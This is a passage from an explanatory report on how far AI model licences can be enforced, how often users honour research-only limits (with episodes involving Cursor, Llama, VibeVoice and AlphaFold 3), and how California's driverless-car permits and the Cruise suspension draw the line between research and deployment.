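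The court still upheld MDY's liability to Blizzard under a separate statute against bypassing access controls. Blizzard ran software called Warden that kept bots off its servers, and MDY had redesigned Glider to escape detection. comma.ai has at least an access control of this kind because it controls its own servers, but a developer that has published its weights usually doesn't. Henderson and Lemley report that the Copyright Office does not regard circumventing a model's guardrails as bypassing an access control. They also doubt that computer-hacking law helps, because the user already has the whole model.

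### Who has agreed to the terms

A contract can forbid conduct that has no link to copyright, such as reading the last ten pages of a book or letting a robot out unsupervised. To enforce the contract, the licensor has to show that the user agreed to it.

American courts usually enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a button. They are much less willing to enforce terms that the site only links to. A notice next to a sign-in button saying that continuing means accepting the terms falls between the two. A university that registers for Waymo's dataset has therefore probably made a contract, as has a company that clicks to accept Meta's terms before downloading Llama.

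Many people get open-weight models from mirrors rather than from the developer. Henderson and Lemley found that people regularly re-upload models with the licence terms changed or missing. Someone who downloads a model from such a mirror hasn't agreed to the original licence, and a contract binds only the people who made it. Courts have occasionally enforced the terms attached to a piece of software against later users, but they are reluctant to let a company control how people use something it doesn't own. If the mirror displays the licence without asking anyone to accept it, the licensor has a somewhat better argument, because the downloader had notice of the terms.

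*Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* points out that a user without the licence text cannot show that anybody gave permission. If copyright covers the weights, someone who downloaded them from a mirror without that text infringes by copying them, however carefully they supervise the robot. Open source licences depend on the threat of an infringement claim, which disappears if copyright does not cover the weights, because the user then needs no permission.

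The licensor may still be able to sue whoever uploaded the copy. But that person may be a student with no money, and a judgment against the student would not stop other people from using the model in their robots.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

Even a properly accepted contract can be unenforceable in the United States. Contract law is state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect, because Congress left such material free on purpose.

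The most useful precedent for a licensor is ProCD v. Zeidenberg, decided in 1996 by the federal appeals court in Chicago. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings to the public for non-commercial use and charged businesses more. Zeidenberg bought the cheaper version and sold access to the listings online. The court enforced the limit even though copyright might not have protected the data, reasoning that a contract affects only its parties, whereas copyright is a right against everyone.

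Courts elsewhere have been less willing to enforce such terms. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim because it sought control over copying, which copyright law governs.

In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, went further in a case that the social network X brought against Bright Data, which collects and sells public posts. He found that enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, because X was imposing standard terms on hundreds of millions of people and creating "its own private copyright system". He distinguished this from a contract that two sophisticated parties had negotiated.

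One of his concerns was fair use, which allows some copying without permission. *Contractual Override* (2025), an article on contracts that remove such exceptions, notes that Congress expressly made a copyright owner's rights subject to those exceptions.

Henderson and Lemley expect different terms to fare differently:

- Bans on using a model's outputs to build a competitor are the most likely to fail, since they resemble the Genius claim and also restrict competition.
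- Limits to non-commercial use have a better chance. A court may treat them as a promise to pay for commercial use, which usually survives. But a licensor that wanted payment could simply charge for it, and a flat ban excludes some users at any price.
- Responsible-use terms have the best chance, because a ban on impersonating people, for example, protects something other than control over copying.

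They do not discuss bans on unattended machines, but such a ban seems to belong with the responsible-use terms because it concerns what a robot does on a pavement and has little to do with copying. That makes the ban weaker under copyright law but more likely to survive as a contract term. The licensor must then rely on contract law, which binds only people who agreed to the licence.

The licensor's motive may also matter. Henderson and Lemley would not protect responsible-use terms that serve as cover for commercial restrictions. Waymo's vehicle ban would be vulnerable on this ground if a judge read it as a way to hold back rivals, which much of its wording suggests it is.

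### How courts have read "non-commercial"

Great Minds publishes a mathematics curriculum under a standard Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy it for non-commercial purposes. Like Waymo's licence, that licence excludes purposes aimed "primarily" at commercial advantage or payment.

School districts paid FedEx's copy shops to print the materials. Great Minds sued FedEx, arguing that a shop copying for profit was a commercial user and owed royalties. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected this argument in *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Services, Inc.* (2018) because FedEx was acting for the schools, whose purpose was educational. A school could have told an employee to make the copies, and the court found no reason in the licence to treat a hired shop differently. If Great Minds wanted to exclude paid contractors, it had to write that into the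 licence.

Great Minds brought a similar suit against Office Depot in California. Creative Commons, which wrote the licence, asked to file a brief supporting the shops' reading, according to Techdirt's *Creative Commons Continues To Try To Help Courts Understand* (2018). The Ninth Circuit also ruled against Great Minds, in 2019.

By this reasoning, a university with a model licensed only for research could pay a robotics company to run its pavement trials, unless the licence prohibited contractors. The trials would still serve the university's purpose, even though the company earned money from them. A fleet operator delivering meals could not rely on the university's permission in the same way, because the deliveries serve its own business. The court drew a related distinction between selling a copying service and selling ready-made copies.

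FedEx conceded that its service was commercial, and Great Minds did not dispute that the schools' use was permitted. The judges therefore did not have to decide the harder question of what a use is "primarily" for when a start-up publishes a paper about a robot and sells the robot a year later.

### Patents and the field of use

Patent law is much better suited than copyright to banning use in certain settings, because a patent owner has the exclusive right to use the invention as well as to make and sell it. Merely running a robot that contains the invention can therefore infringe the patent.

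The US Supreme Court's 1938 decision in General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric allowed patent owners to limit a licence to a particular field of use. The patents covered amplifiers that worked equally well in home radios and cinemas. The patent owners reserved the cinema business for some companies and licensed others, including the Transformer Company, to make and sell amplifiers only for home use. The Transformer Company sold some to General Talking Pictures for use in cinemas, and both companies knew that the licence did not allow this. The Court held that both had infringed, even though the licence would have allowed the Transformer Company to sell the same amplifiers for home use.

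A developer could license a patented method for steering delivery robots for research and reserve its use in unattended deliveries. The developer could then sue an operator who had never seen the licence, since in the United States a person can infringe a patent without knowing it exists. An operator who trained entirely new weights would also infringe if the robot used the patented method.

However, the developer needs a valid patent in the country where the robot runs, and must show that the robot uses every element of the claimed invention. That may be difficult with a neural network, because it is hard to tell how one works from its weights. Courts also reject some software patents for claiming only an abstract idea.

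The Supreme Court has since held, in Impression Products v. Lexmark (2017), that once a patent owner sells an item, or allows a licensee to sell it, patent law no longer restricts what the buyer does with it. It is unclear how this applies to a free download. In any case, NVIDIA has given up the option of using patents to restrict how its Alpamayo models are used, because their licence, OpenMDW-1.1, grants patent rights without limiting the field of use.

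### The "mirage" argument and some replies

Henderson and Lemley conclude that the terms of AI licences are "built on a house of sand", above all for models with open weights. They also doubt that developers will want to test those terms in court. A company that trained its model on other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, would be asking a judge to enforce its own. If it won, website owners could use the ruling against it, and if it lost, the ruling would weaken everyone's terms, including the company's.

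Henderson and Lemley mostly welcome this. They consider it hypocritical for AI companies to argue that training on the public's data is fair use and then forbid others to train on their models' outputs. They also object that such terms discourage safety research, as NVIDIA's strict guardrail clause could. Llama 3.2's policy prohibits removing safety measures, with no exception for researchers.

One reply is that a licence term can change behaviour without reaching a court. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, advises companies that the licence may be the first legal issue to consider with an open-weight model. Henderson and Lemley accept that businesses may comply to avoid an expensive lawsuit, even one they would probably win. This argument is strong for a fleet operator with investors and a legal department, but weak for a hobbyist, whom nobody is likely to sue.

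Another reply is that the argument applies less strongly to contracts than to copyright. The Seventh Circuit, which decided ProCD, would probably still enforce a non-commercial term against anyone who clicked to accept it, and Henderson and Lemley themselves say that some terms may hold in that circuit. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, describes contracts as the industry's workaround for controlling what models learn, and proposes a framework for courts judging such terms. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting "the last real line of defence". Licensors who make every user register and accept the terms, as Waymo does for its data, are in a much stronger position than those who publish a file without requiring acceptance, but they lose much of the benefit of publishing openly.

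Henderson and Lemley think enforcing some narrow responsible-use terms would be desirable because developers could then act against harms that legislators have not addressed. But they worry that enforcement would depend on the developer's interests, and companies are more likely to sue a competitor than a careless user. For example, a developer has more reason to sue a rival fleet that takes its customers than to sue an enthusiast whose robot frightens people in a park.

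Henderson and Lemley would therefore prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly. California's AI Transparency Act instead requires developers to include a licence term obliging users to preserve the marking that identifies AI-generated content. If the licence is unenforceable, much of that duty is too. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes voiding harmful terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. The penalty might make developers write shorter licences, but it could also discourage a cautious developer from including a safety term that no court has yet considered.

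### A research-only model in an unattended robot

Suppose a developer publishes weights that steer a pavement robot. The licence allows research only and requires a person to approve each manoeuvre. The developer charges $5,000 a year per robot for commercial use. A university clicks to accept the terms, and one of its students then posts the weights on a file-sharing page with no licence attached. An operator in the United States downloads them there, installs them in one robot and sends it out to deliver meals with nobody watching it.

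| Route | Likely claim | Likely remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The operator copied the weights without permission | Injunction; damages | Showing that copyright covers weights |
| Contract, against the operator | Breach of the research and supervision terms | Damages; perhaps an injunction | The operator never agreed |
| Contract, against the university | The student shared the weights without the licence | Damages | Proving a loss, and that the student's act was the university's |
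| Patent | The robot uses a patented method without permission | A reasonable royalty; perhaps an injunction | Having a patent, and proving that the robot uses the method |

If copyright protected the weights, the developer's claim would be simple. The operator had no licence to make the first copy, so the developer would not need to rely on the supervision term. Before suing, the developer would have to apply to register the copyright, and the Copyright Office might refuse on the ground that no human wrote the weights. The developer could still sue after a refusal, but it would start the case with the Office's opinion against it.

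The operator has a complete defence to a contract claim because it accepted no terms. Evidence that the operator knew about the licence, perhaps from an email or an earlier visit to the official page, would not show that it agreed to the terms. A claim that the operator interfered with the university's contract would also be weak, because the student had already posted the file when the operator found it.

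Trade secret law is no use either. It protects secrets, and the developer published this one.

Whether a court ever hears these arguments may depend on the amount at stake. If the robot ran for six months, the developer lost $2,500 in fees, far less than a lawsuit costs. For a fleet of 200 robots, the loss would be $500,000, and suing would begin to make sense. Copyright law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, even where the loss is small, but generally only if the owner registered the work before the infringement began.

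The developer would also have to discover the breach, and watching the robot on the pavement would not show whose model it runs. A fingerprint that made the robot respond oddly to a particular image might reveal the source, and a court could order the operator to hand over the weights for comparison. Proof that the operator broke the supervision term would probably have to come from its own records, which may not exist.

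The developer would have to prove copying, a promise or the use of an invention, depending on which of these routes it took. It would not have to prove that the robot was dangerous, so an operator could win or lose regardless of its safety record.

If a robot running the licensed model knocks down a pedestrian, the pedestrian ordinarily cannot sue for breach of the licence because they are not a party to it. American courts sometimes let an outsider enforce a contract made for that person's benefit, but a lawyer would struggle to show that a model licence was meant to give rights to passers-by. The licence's disclaimers don't bind the pedestrian either.

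The pedestrian would sue the operator for negligence. The licence could help as evidence, since an operator who had read that the model was for supervised research would find it hard to claim that unattended use seemed safe. But this operator downloaded the model from a page without the licence, so may never have seen the warning. The pedestrian might then have to prove carelessness another way, such as by showing that the operator never tested whether the robot stops for people.

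## Whether users keep to the boundary

No developer is known to have sued over a model licence, so for now the boundary holds only where users choose to respect it. No published study appears to have measured how often they do. Researchers have instead measured what happens to licence labels and notices as people copy and modify models in public, which is easier to observe.

### Labels that change from one model to the next

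*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to compare fine-tuned models with the models they came from. The licence label changed in about 48,000 of 320,065 such pairs, or 14.98 per cent.

Some licence changes matter little, such as a switch from MIT to Apache 2.0, but the general trend was from restrictive licences to looser ones. Google's licence for its Gemma language models requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement, yet when the label on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. Labels also tended to change from a non-commercial Creative Commons licence to MIT. The trend wasn't uniform, as models also tended to move towards another non-commercial licence and a version of OpenRAIL.

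Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of being sued, but carelessness would explain their data equally well. The documentation for a fine-tuned model was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivative models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Someone who lets a program write the model's description may not have thought about the licence. About 85 per cent of the pairs of parent and derivative models kept the same licence label.

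### Conflicts between models and applications

The licence labels diverge much more when developers build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They kept only programs that loaded a model, excluding those that just mentioned one in a comment, and compared the licences of the remaining 6,999 models and about 136,000 projects.

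The study found a conflict in 35.5 per cent of 362,424 comparisons between a model's licence and an application's. In most of these conflicts, the model had an AI licence with special terms, such as use restrictions, and the application had a permissive licence. Another 7 per cent of the conflicts (8,980) involved models with non-commercial licences in permissively licensed applications.

The headline figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. The rate was 3.2 per cent under the European Union's compatibility table and 1.1 per cent under a table from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably object that these tables leave out the terms found in AI licences, but their own rule may count too many conflicts. A program that names a model on Hugging Face can download it when somebody runs the program, so the programmer may never have shared the model. In that case, an MIT licence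 on the program covers only the programmer's code, and a term that binds people who share the model may not apply to the programmer.

Suppose a model for steering delivery robots has a non-commercial licence, and four developers write programs that load it. Those who publish their code release it under the MIT licence.

| What the developer does | Would the study find a conflict? | Does the developer break the non-commercial limit? |
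|---|---|---|
| A student tests the robot in simulation and publishes the code | Yes | No |
| A company runs a fleet with the owner's permission and publishes the code | Yes | No |
| A company runs a fleet without permission and publishes the code | Yes | Yes |
| A company runs a fleet without permission and keeps the code private | No | Yes |

The study would treat the student the same as the unlicensed fleet with public code, and would miss the fleet with private code. A mismatch between licences is therefore only a reason to ask what somebody is doing with a model.

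### Notices that nobody had a reason to remove

People also leave out licence notices when they gain nothing by doing so. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined works labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, permissive licences that require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice with the work. Of 4,077 models with these labels, 95.8 per cent lacked the full licence text. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent publishers, only seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice.

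The researchers then checked whether applications kept the notice from the few models that had both. They did so in only 121 of 2,104 links between a model and an application, or 5.75 per cent.

If developers routinely drop licence notices that would be no burden to keep, a missing notice on a non-commercial model is weak evidence that somebody was trying to escape the restriction. The loss still matters, because a pass-through term depends on the next user learning of the limit from the notice.

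The habit of leaving out the licence text or notice may be fairly easy to change. On GitHub, where programmers expect to find a licence file, 74.2 per cent of applications had both. Hugging Face asks publishers to put a licence label in the model's description, and many apparently add nothing more.

Restricted training data is harder to trace. Jewitt and colleagues found that developers declared the training data for only 7.1 per cent of 1.9 million models. If a company trained a pedestrian detector on Waymo's clips and didn't mention it, this kind of audit would not link the detector to the clips.

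### Cursor and the missing Kimi name

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. Someone then found an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", which pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, K2.5's licence kept Kimi K2's rule that large products must display the model's name in their interface. Cursor's reported revenue was about $167 million a month, more than eight times the revenue threshold for that rule.

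Moonshot did not treat this as a breach, although it looks like an obvious one. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". A separate agreement could have replaced the public licence, including the duty to display the name, but the statement doesn't mention that duty. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Moonshot had waived it, Fireworks had failed to pass it on, or Moonshot preferred to avoid a dispute with a valuable customer.

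Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that "it was a miss" not to mention Kimi in the launch post, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports. The licence concerned the product's interface, not the post. The relationship evidently survived, because Cursor also built its next model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

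Hosting makes this sort of confusion more likely, because a host's customer may deal only with the host's terms, while a company that downloads a model will often find the licence beside the weights. The episode was also unusually easy to discover, since the product was famous and many programmers were curious about it. A bookkeeping firm that used a hosted model in the same way would not attract that attention.

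### A military chatbot built on Llama

Meta's ban on military use was much clearer than any duty Cursor may have had, but researchers linked to the Chinese military still used Meta's Llama 2 model. In a June 2024 paper, six researchers from three institutions described building a tool called ChatBIT on the model's 13-billion-parameter version, according to a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2024). Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers designed ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions.

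The paper is good evidence that the researchers adapted Llama for a military purpose, but it does not show that any military unit used the result. The evidence is also unusual, because the people who broke the licence's restriction published an account of doing so. A unit that adapted the model without publishing would not appear in any count.

RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, observes that enforcing Meta's ban "remains a challenge". To enforce it, Meta would have to bring a claim against part of a foreign state's military over a file it had given away and could not recall. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that he did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar" (Pakistan Today, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*).

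The ban may have worked better on arms companies in countries where Meta could sue them. We can't tell from ChatBIT, because a company that reads the policy and picks another model leaves no evidence of having done so.

### VibeVoice, for research only under an MIT licence

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, a speech model that could turn a script into 90 minutes of conversation between up to four voices. The company removed the code eleven days later. On the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice*, it explains that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but it does not describe those uses or say how it discovered them.

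Microsoft had stated in the model card, which survives in a copy as Jinstudio's *VibeVoice*, that the model was for research only. The card says the release is "not intended or licensed" for several purposes, including imitating a real person's voice without recorded consent. It also rules out anything "prohibited by MIT License", though that licence prohibits almost nothing. As with openpilot's research notice, a user could read the card as binding or as advice attached to a licence that permits almost everything.

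Developers who wanted to keep the model chose the second reading. *Embedded VibeVoice* (vibingvoice) cites the MIT licence as the reason for copying the code into another program after Microsoft removed it. *ViPodspeak* (brenth82) is a copy of a community version that preserves the code and adds unofficial tools for further training. Meta could say that nobody had permission to pass on LLaMA's weights when they leaked, but Microsoft had apparently given everyone that permission in advance.

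About a year after the release, a copy of a larger version that Microsoft had withdrawn was still available on Hugging Face. The uploader had kept the research-only wording in full, as Hugging Face's *VibeVoice* shows. An audit of notices would score this copy well, even though the notice reveals nothing about what people do with the model. But the page recorded only three downloads in a month, so the survival of a copy is not evidence of wide use either. (Microsoft left its own smaller version online, and the file list in Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* contains no licence file.)

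When Microsoft released a real-time speech model in December 2025, it relied less on written restrictions. According to the notes published with the code, it supplied the voices in an embedded format to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and told users who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. A skilled programmer may find a way round this, but it also works on users who never open the model card.

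### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3

With AlphaFold 3, by contrast, companies mostly seem to have responded to the limit by building their own version. Google DeepMind announced the model in May 2024. It predicts the shapes of proteins together with other molecules, including drugs, so pharmaceutical companies were eager to use it. At first, people outside Google's group could use it only through a website with a daily quota. Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery company, had full access and commercial rights.

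More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter protesting how little DeepMind had disclosed, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. DeepMind later released the weights, at its discretion, only to applicants from non-commercial organisations. The access form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, forbids recipients to share the weights outside their organisation or to train similar models on the output. Each file contains an identifier tied to the application, so DeepMind could trace a leaked copy to the person who requested it. The other licensors in these episodes appear to have had no such tool.

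Rebuilding the model did not require breaking these terms. DeepMind had published a paper describing the method, and other groups could train new weights themselves:

- The company Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024.
- A laboratory at MIT released Boltz-1 two months later, with its training code, weights and data under the MIT licence, as MIT Jameel Clinic announced.
- The OpenFold project, led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University, released OpenFold3 in October 2025 and allowed commercial use.

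Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News (*The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*) that OpenFold3, a copy of AlphaFold 3, still differed from the original in some ways, partly because AlphaFold 3's creators had used tricks that appear in neither the paper nor the code. By 2026, however, ByteDance reported that Protenix, its own version, outperformed AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests with comparable training data and model size.

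Drug companies helped pay for OpenFold because they did not want to depend on Google. The project had used about $17 million worth of donated computing by December 2025. Split 37 ways, that is about $460,000 each, which Understanding AI points out is cheaper than licensing a model from a commercial supplier.

DeepMind's limit on commercial use had a real effect, since companies that ignored it would have had less need of a replacement. It delayed commercial use of this kind of model by about six months for companies that found Boltz-1 good enough, and by 17 months for those that waited for OpenFold3. DeepMind's reason for the limit was commercial, but a developer who reserved a use for safety reasons would face the same problem. Once one group pays to rebuild the model, it can release its version without the original conditions for anyone to download.

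Some of the rebuilders have since adopted commercial limits themselves. Boltz, the company that grew out of the MIT project, now sells access to newer proprietary models, and six of the world's 20 largest drug companies pay for its platform, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026).

### Institutions that check before they use

Universities provide some of the clearest evidence that people take these limits seriously. Monash University in Australia installs the AlphaFold 3 software on its shared computers but makes each researcher get the weights from Google. This is meant to ensure that researchers understand the legal limits, according to Monash University's *AlphaFold 3*, which also recommends legal advice for any project that might have commercial interests. The University of Manchester requires researchers to read the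 terms and state that they agree before it gives them access, according to its *Alphafold 3*.

These checks happen before anyone has broken the licence, and they reach people who might otherwise have accepted its terms without reading them. But they only record what a researcher promises at the start, so if the project gains a commercial sponsor a year later, the researcher has to remember the promise.

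The law firm Foley Hoag thinks many users don't keep to the boundary. Its *The AI Tools Speeding Up Drug Discovery Come With Risky Fine Print* (2026) says that company researchers routinely accept such licences without reading them, and that university researchers often assume their employer's non-commercial status covers everything they do. The firm gives the example of a professor who uses the AlphaFold website in a project paid for by a biotechnology company. If the company gets rights to the results, the project may count as commercial, even if the professor works for a university. Foley Hoag provides no figures and sells advice on this problem, but the mistake it describes is plausible.

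Drug companies seem both to keep to the boundary and to cross it. Some fund an open model so that they don't have to rely on Google's, but some of their scientists may be clicking through Google's terms to use its model, so a company's policy is not a reliable guide to what all its employees do.

### Whether tiers mainly restrain careful users

Licence tiers may stop only the people who were never going to cause trouble. Monash researchers seek legal advice, for example, while an anonymous uploader reposts a withdrawn voice model. If this pattern held for autonomous systems, a tier could remove the better operators and leave the worse ones.

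Suppose 1,000 operators each want to run one delivery robot unattended. 800 are careful and would have one accident a year per 100 robots, while the other 200 are careless and would have ten a year per 100 robots. Suppose also that a licence reserving unattended use deters 600 of the careful operators but only 20 of the careless ones.

| | Careful operators | Careless operators | Accidents a year | Accidents per 100 robots |
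|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the licence limit | 800 | 200 | 28 | 2.8 |
| With the licence limit | 200 | 180 | 20 | 5.3 |

The limit prevents eight accidents, even though the average robot on the pavement is now more dangerous. It also keeps 620 robots off the pavement, most of which would have been fairly safe. However, restaurants still want their meals delivered, and if the careless operators added more than 80 robots to meet that demand, there would be more accidents than before. The case against tiers therefore depends on showing both that they deter careful operators more than careless ones and that careless operators then take over enough of the work to cause more accidents overall.

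There is little evidence for either claim. The episodes suggest that organisations with something to lose pay more attention to licences, but Cursor had plenty to lose and still left out Kimi's name. More importantly, how carefully people follow licences may not indicate how carefully they test robots. A company with a large legal department could obey every licence and still test its robots' brakes less thoroughly than a hobbyist who never reads licences. The studies of labels cannot settle this because they have no data on how anyone tested or supervised a system.

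### Data that would test it

A proper test would start from deployed systems instead of public files. Researchers would take a random sample of, say, delivery robots and find out which model each one runs, whether the model's licence allows that use, and whether the operator has separate permission. They would also need to record what testing the operator did before deployment, how closely anyone supervises the robot, and how many accidents it has had. Accident reports alone would not be enough, since crashes have revealed some uses of openpilot's forks but not how many forks are on the road without crashing.

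Hosts and licensors already hold some information about whether users comply. Fireworks must know which customers run Kimi models on its computers, and Moonshot knows which companies have agreements. Comparing the two lists would show how many large customers who use a host lack permission. DeepMind could count how many of its AlphaFold 3 identifiers appear in leaked files. In its original VibeVoice model card, Microsoft promised quarterly statistics on logged requests, but these would presumably leave out people who run a modified copy on their own computers.

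NVIDIA's decision to open its Alpamayo driving models to commercial use in August 2026 offers a natural experiment. If the earlier limit mainly held back careful companies, those that waited for the change should have better testing records than those that started commercial work without permission. If few companies started early, the limit held back nearly everyone. Finding out would depend on companies admitting that they started early, because download counts don't show which users did commercial work.

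Survey researchers can estimate how many companies break these licences without exposing any one of them. Each company tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, the company answers "yes" regardless of the truth. If it lands tails, the company answers honestly whether it has used a model in a way the licence reserves. If 300 of 500 companies answer "yes", about 250 did so because they tossed heads. The other 50 are among the roughly 250 that tossed tails, so the rate of unlicensed use is about 20 per cent. Adding a question about safety testing before deployment would start to show whether companies that ignore licences also tend to skip the tests.

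## Government permits and exemptions that draw the same line

Governments can require evidence of safety even from people who have never seen a licence, while licensors rarely ask for it. California does this for driverless cars by issuing separate permits for testing and for putting them into service. US rules on laboratory tests and the EU's AI Act also regulate research more lightly than deployment, but they let developers decide, at least at first, whether their work counts as research.

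### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. A company must first test with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then apply for commercial deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

The rules for that last stage, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, define deployment as any operation on public roads outside an authorised testing programme. This definition applies whether or not anyone pays, so a person who sends an empty car to fetch their own groceries is deploying it. Payment does matter during testing, because California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allows a test car to carry members of the public only if nobody pays for the ride.

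The permit rules apply to "manufacturers", which includes anyone who installs autonomous technology in a vehicle. A university lab that fits its own system to a car probably counts. People who use openpilot don't, because the rules cover only systems that can do all the driving under some conditions, and openpilot needs a driver who watches the road.

| Permit (ordinary cars) | Main evidence the company must give | Regular reports | Usual notice before suspension |
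|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A safety case; proof that it can pay $5 million in damages | Monthly, on system failures | 15 days |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver; an updated safety case; records of crashes, failures and hard braking | Monthly, on cars that got stuck | 15 days |
| Driverless deployment | 50,000 miles of testing without a driver; an updated safety case; records of crashes, hard braking and stuck cars | Quarterly, on miles driven and cars that got stuck | 30 days |

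A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It must explain, among other things, how the company tests the software, protects it from hackers and responds to crashes. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the safety case.

Suppose the shuttle company from the Waymo example wants to run ten driverless cars in Sacramento. It first tests them on a closed course that imitates the streets where they will run. It then pays $3,600, submits its safety case and puts a trained employee in each driver's seat. If each car covers 100 miles a day, the fleet reaches 50,000 miles in 50 days.

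Before removing the drivers, the company must report every failure in the past year that forced a driver to take over, and its cause. It must also certify that firefighters and police can reach its remote staff within 30 seconds. After another 50 days of driving, it can apply for deployment. It must certify that it is satisfied the cars are safe, and the DMV must also be satisfied.

The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. If the cars drive 50,000 miles without a serious crash, we can be 95 per cent confident only that their serious crash rate is below about one per 17,000 miles. (The usual shortcut is to divide three by the number of miles.) American drivers have roughly one police-recorded crash every half a million miles. The requirement can therefore reveal a car that crashes very often, but it cannot show that a car drives as well as a person. The DMV has to rely on the safety case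 for that. Companies submit a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and its evidence, so the DMV may not see the underlying test data unless it asks.

Even so, the shuttle company would have to explain its system to an outsider before the first test drive on a public road, and again before removing the driver, which is far more than any of the AI licences require.

### Reports, restrictions and suspensions

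After the DMV grants a permit, companies must still send it their federal crash reports, and each car must record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance. The company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the DMV can also send its own notices demanding information about risky behaviour.

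If something goes wrong, the DMV can cut the number of cars, the area or the hours of operation, or require a person in the vehicle. It can also suspend or revoke the permit. The usual notice periods don't apply if the cars pose an "imminent hazard", or if a company with a deployment permit has misrepresented safety information. The company can demand a hearing, but an immediate suspension stays in force while it waits.

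### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023 under an earlier version of these rules. On the evening of 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and knocked them into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard and stopped with the pedestrian underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour.

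Cruise met officials from the DMV and the highway patrol the next day and showed them video from the taxi's cameras. In the suspension order, California DMV (2023) stated that the video ended at the first stop and Cruise did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned of that movement from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise denied withholding any video, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023). It later admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

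On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect. The taxi had been operating under the deployment permit, but the DMV suspended the testing permit too because the taxi's behaviour suggested that Cruise's test cars could not respond safely to a trapped pedestrian either. The DMV also said that Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge whether the test cars were safe.

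California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) confirms that there was "no set time" for the suspension to end, and the order required Cruise to show that it had corrected the faults before it resumed. Police could impound any car that Cruise ran in the meantime. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, as CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis* reported, so it could still collect evidence that it had fixed the problem. It never returned to driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

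The DMV stopped the service 22 days after the crash without proving a breach of contract or any financial loss. Under most of the licences described earlier, a licensor whose model was steering the taxi would have had no right to see the video.

The DMV depended on Cruise to tell the truth, and only found out that it hadn't because another agency had better information. The 2026 rules do not entirely fix this. They require the data recorder to cover the 30 seconds before a collision, but the footage that mattered in Cruise's case came afterwards. The DMV can ask for later footage, but it has to know there is something to ask for.

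### Sending Waymo back to safety drivers

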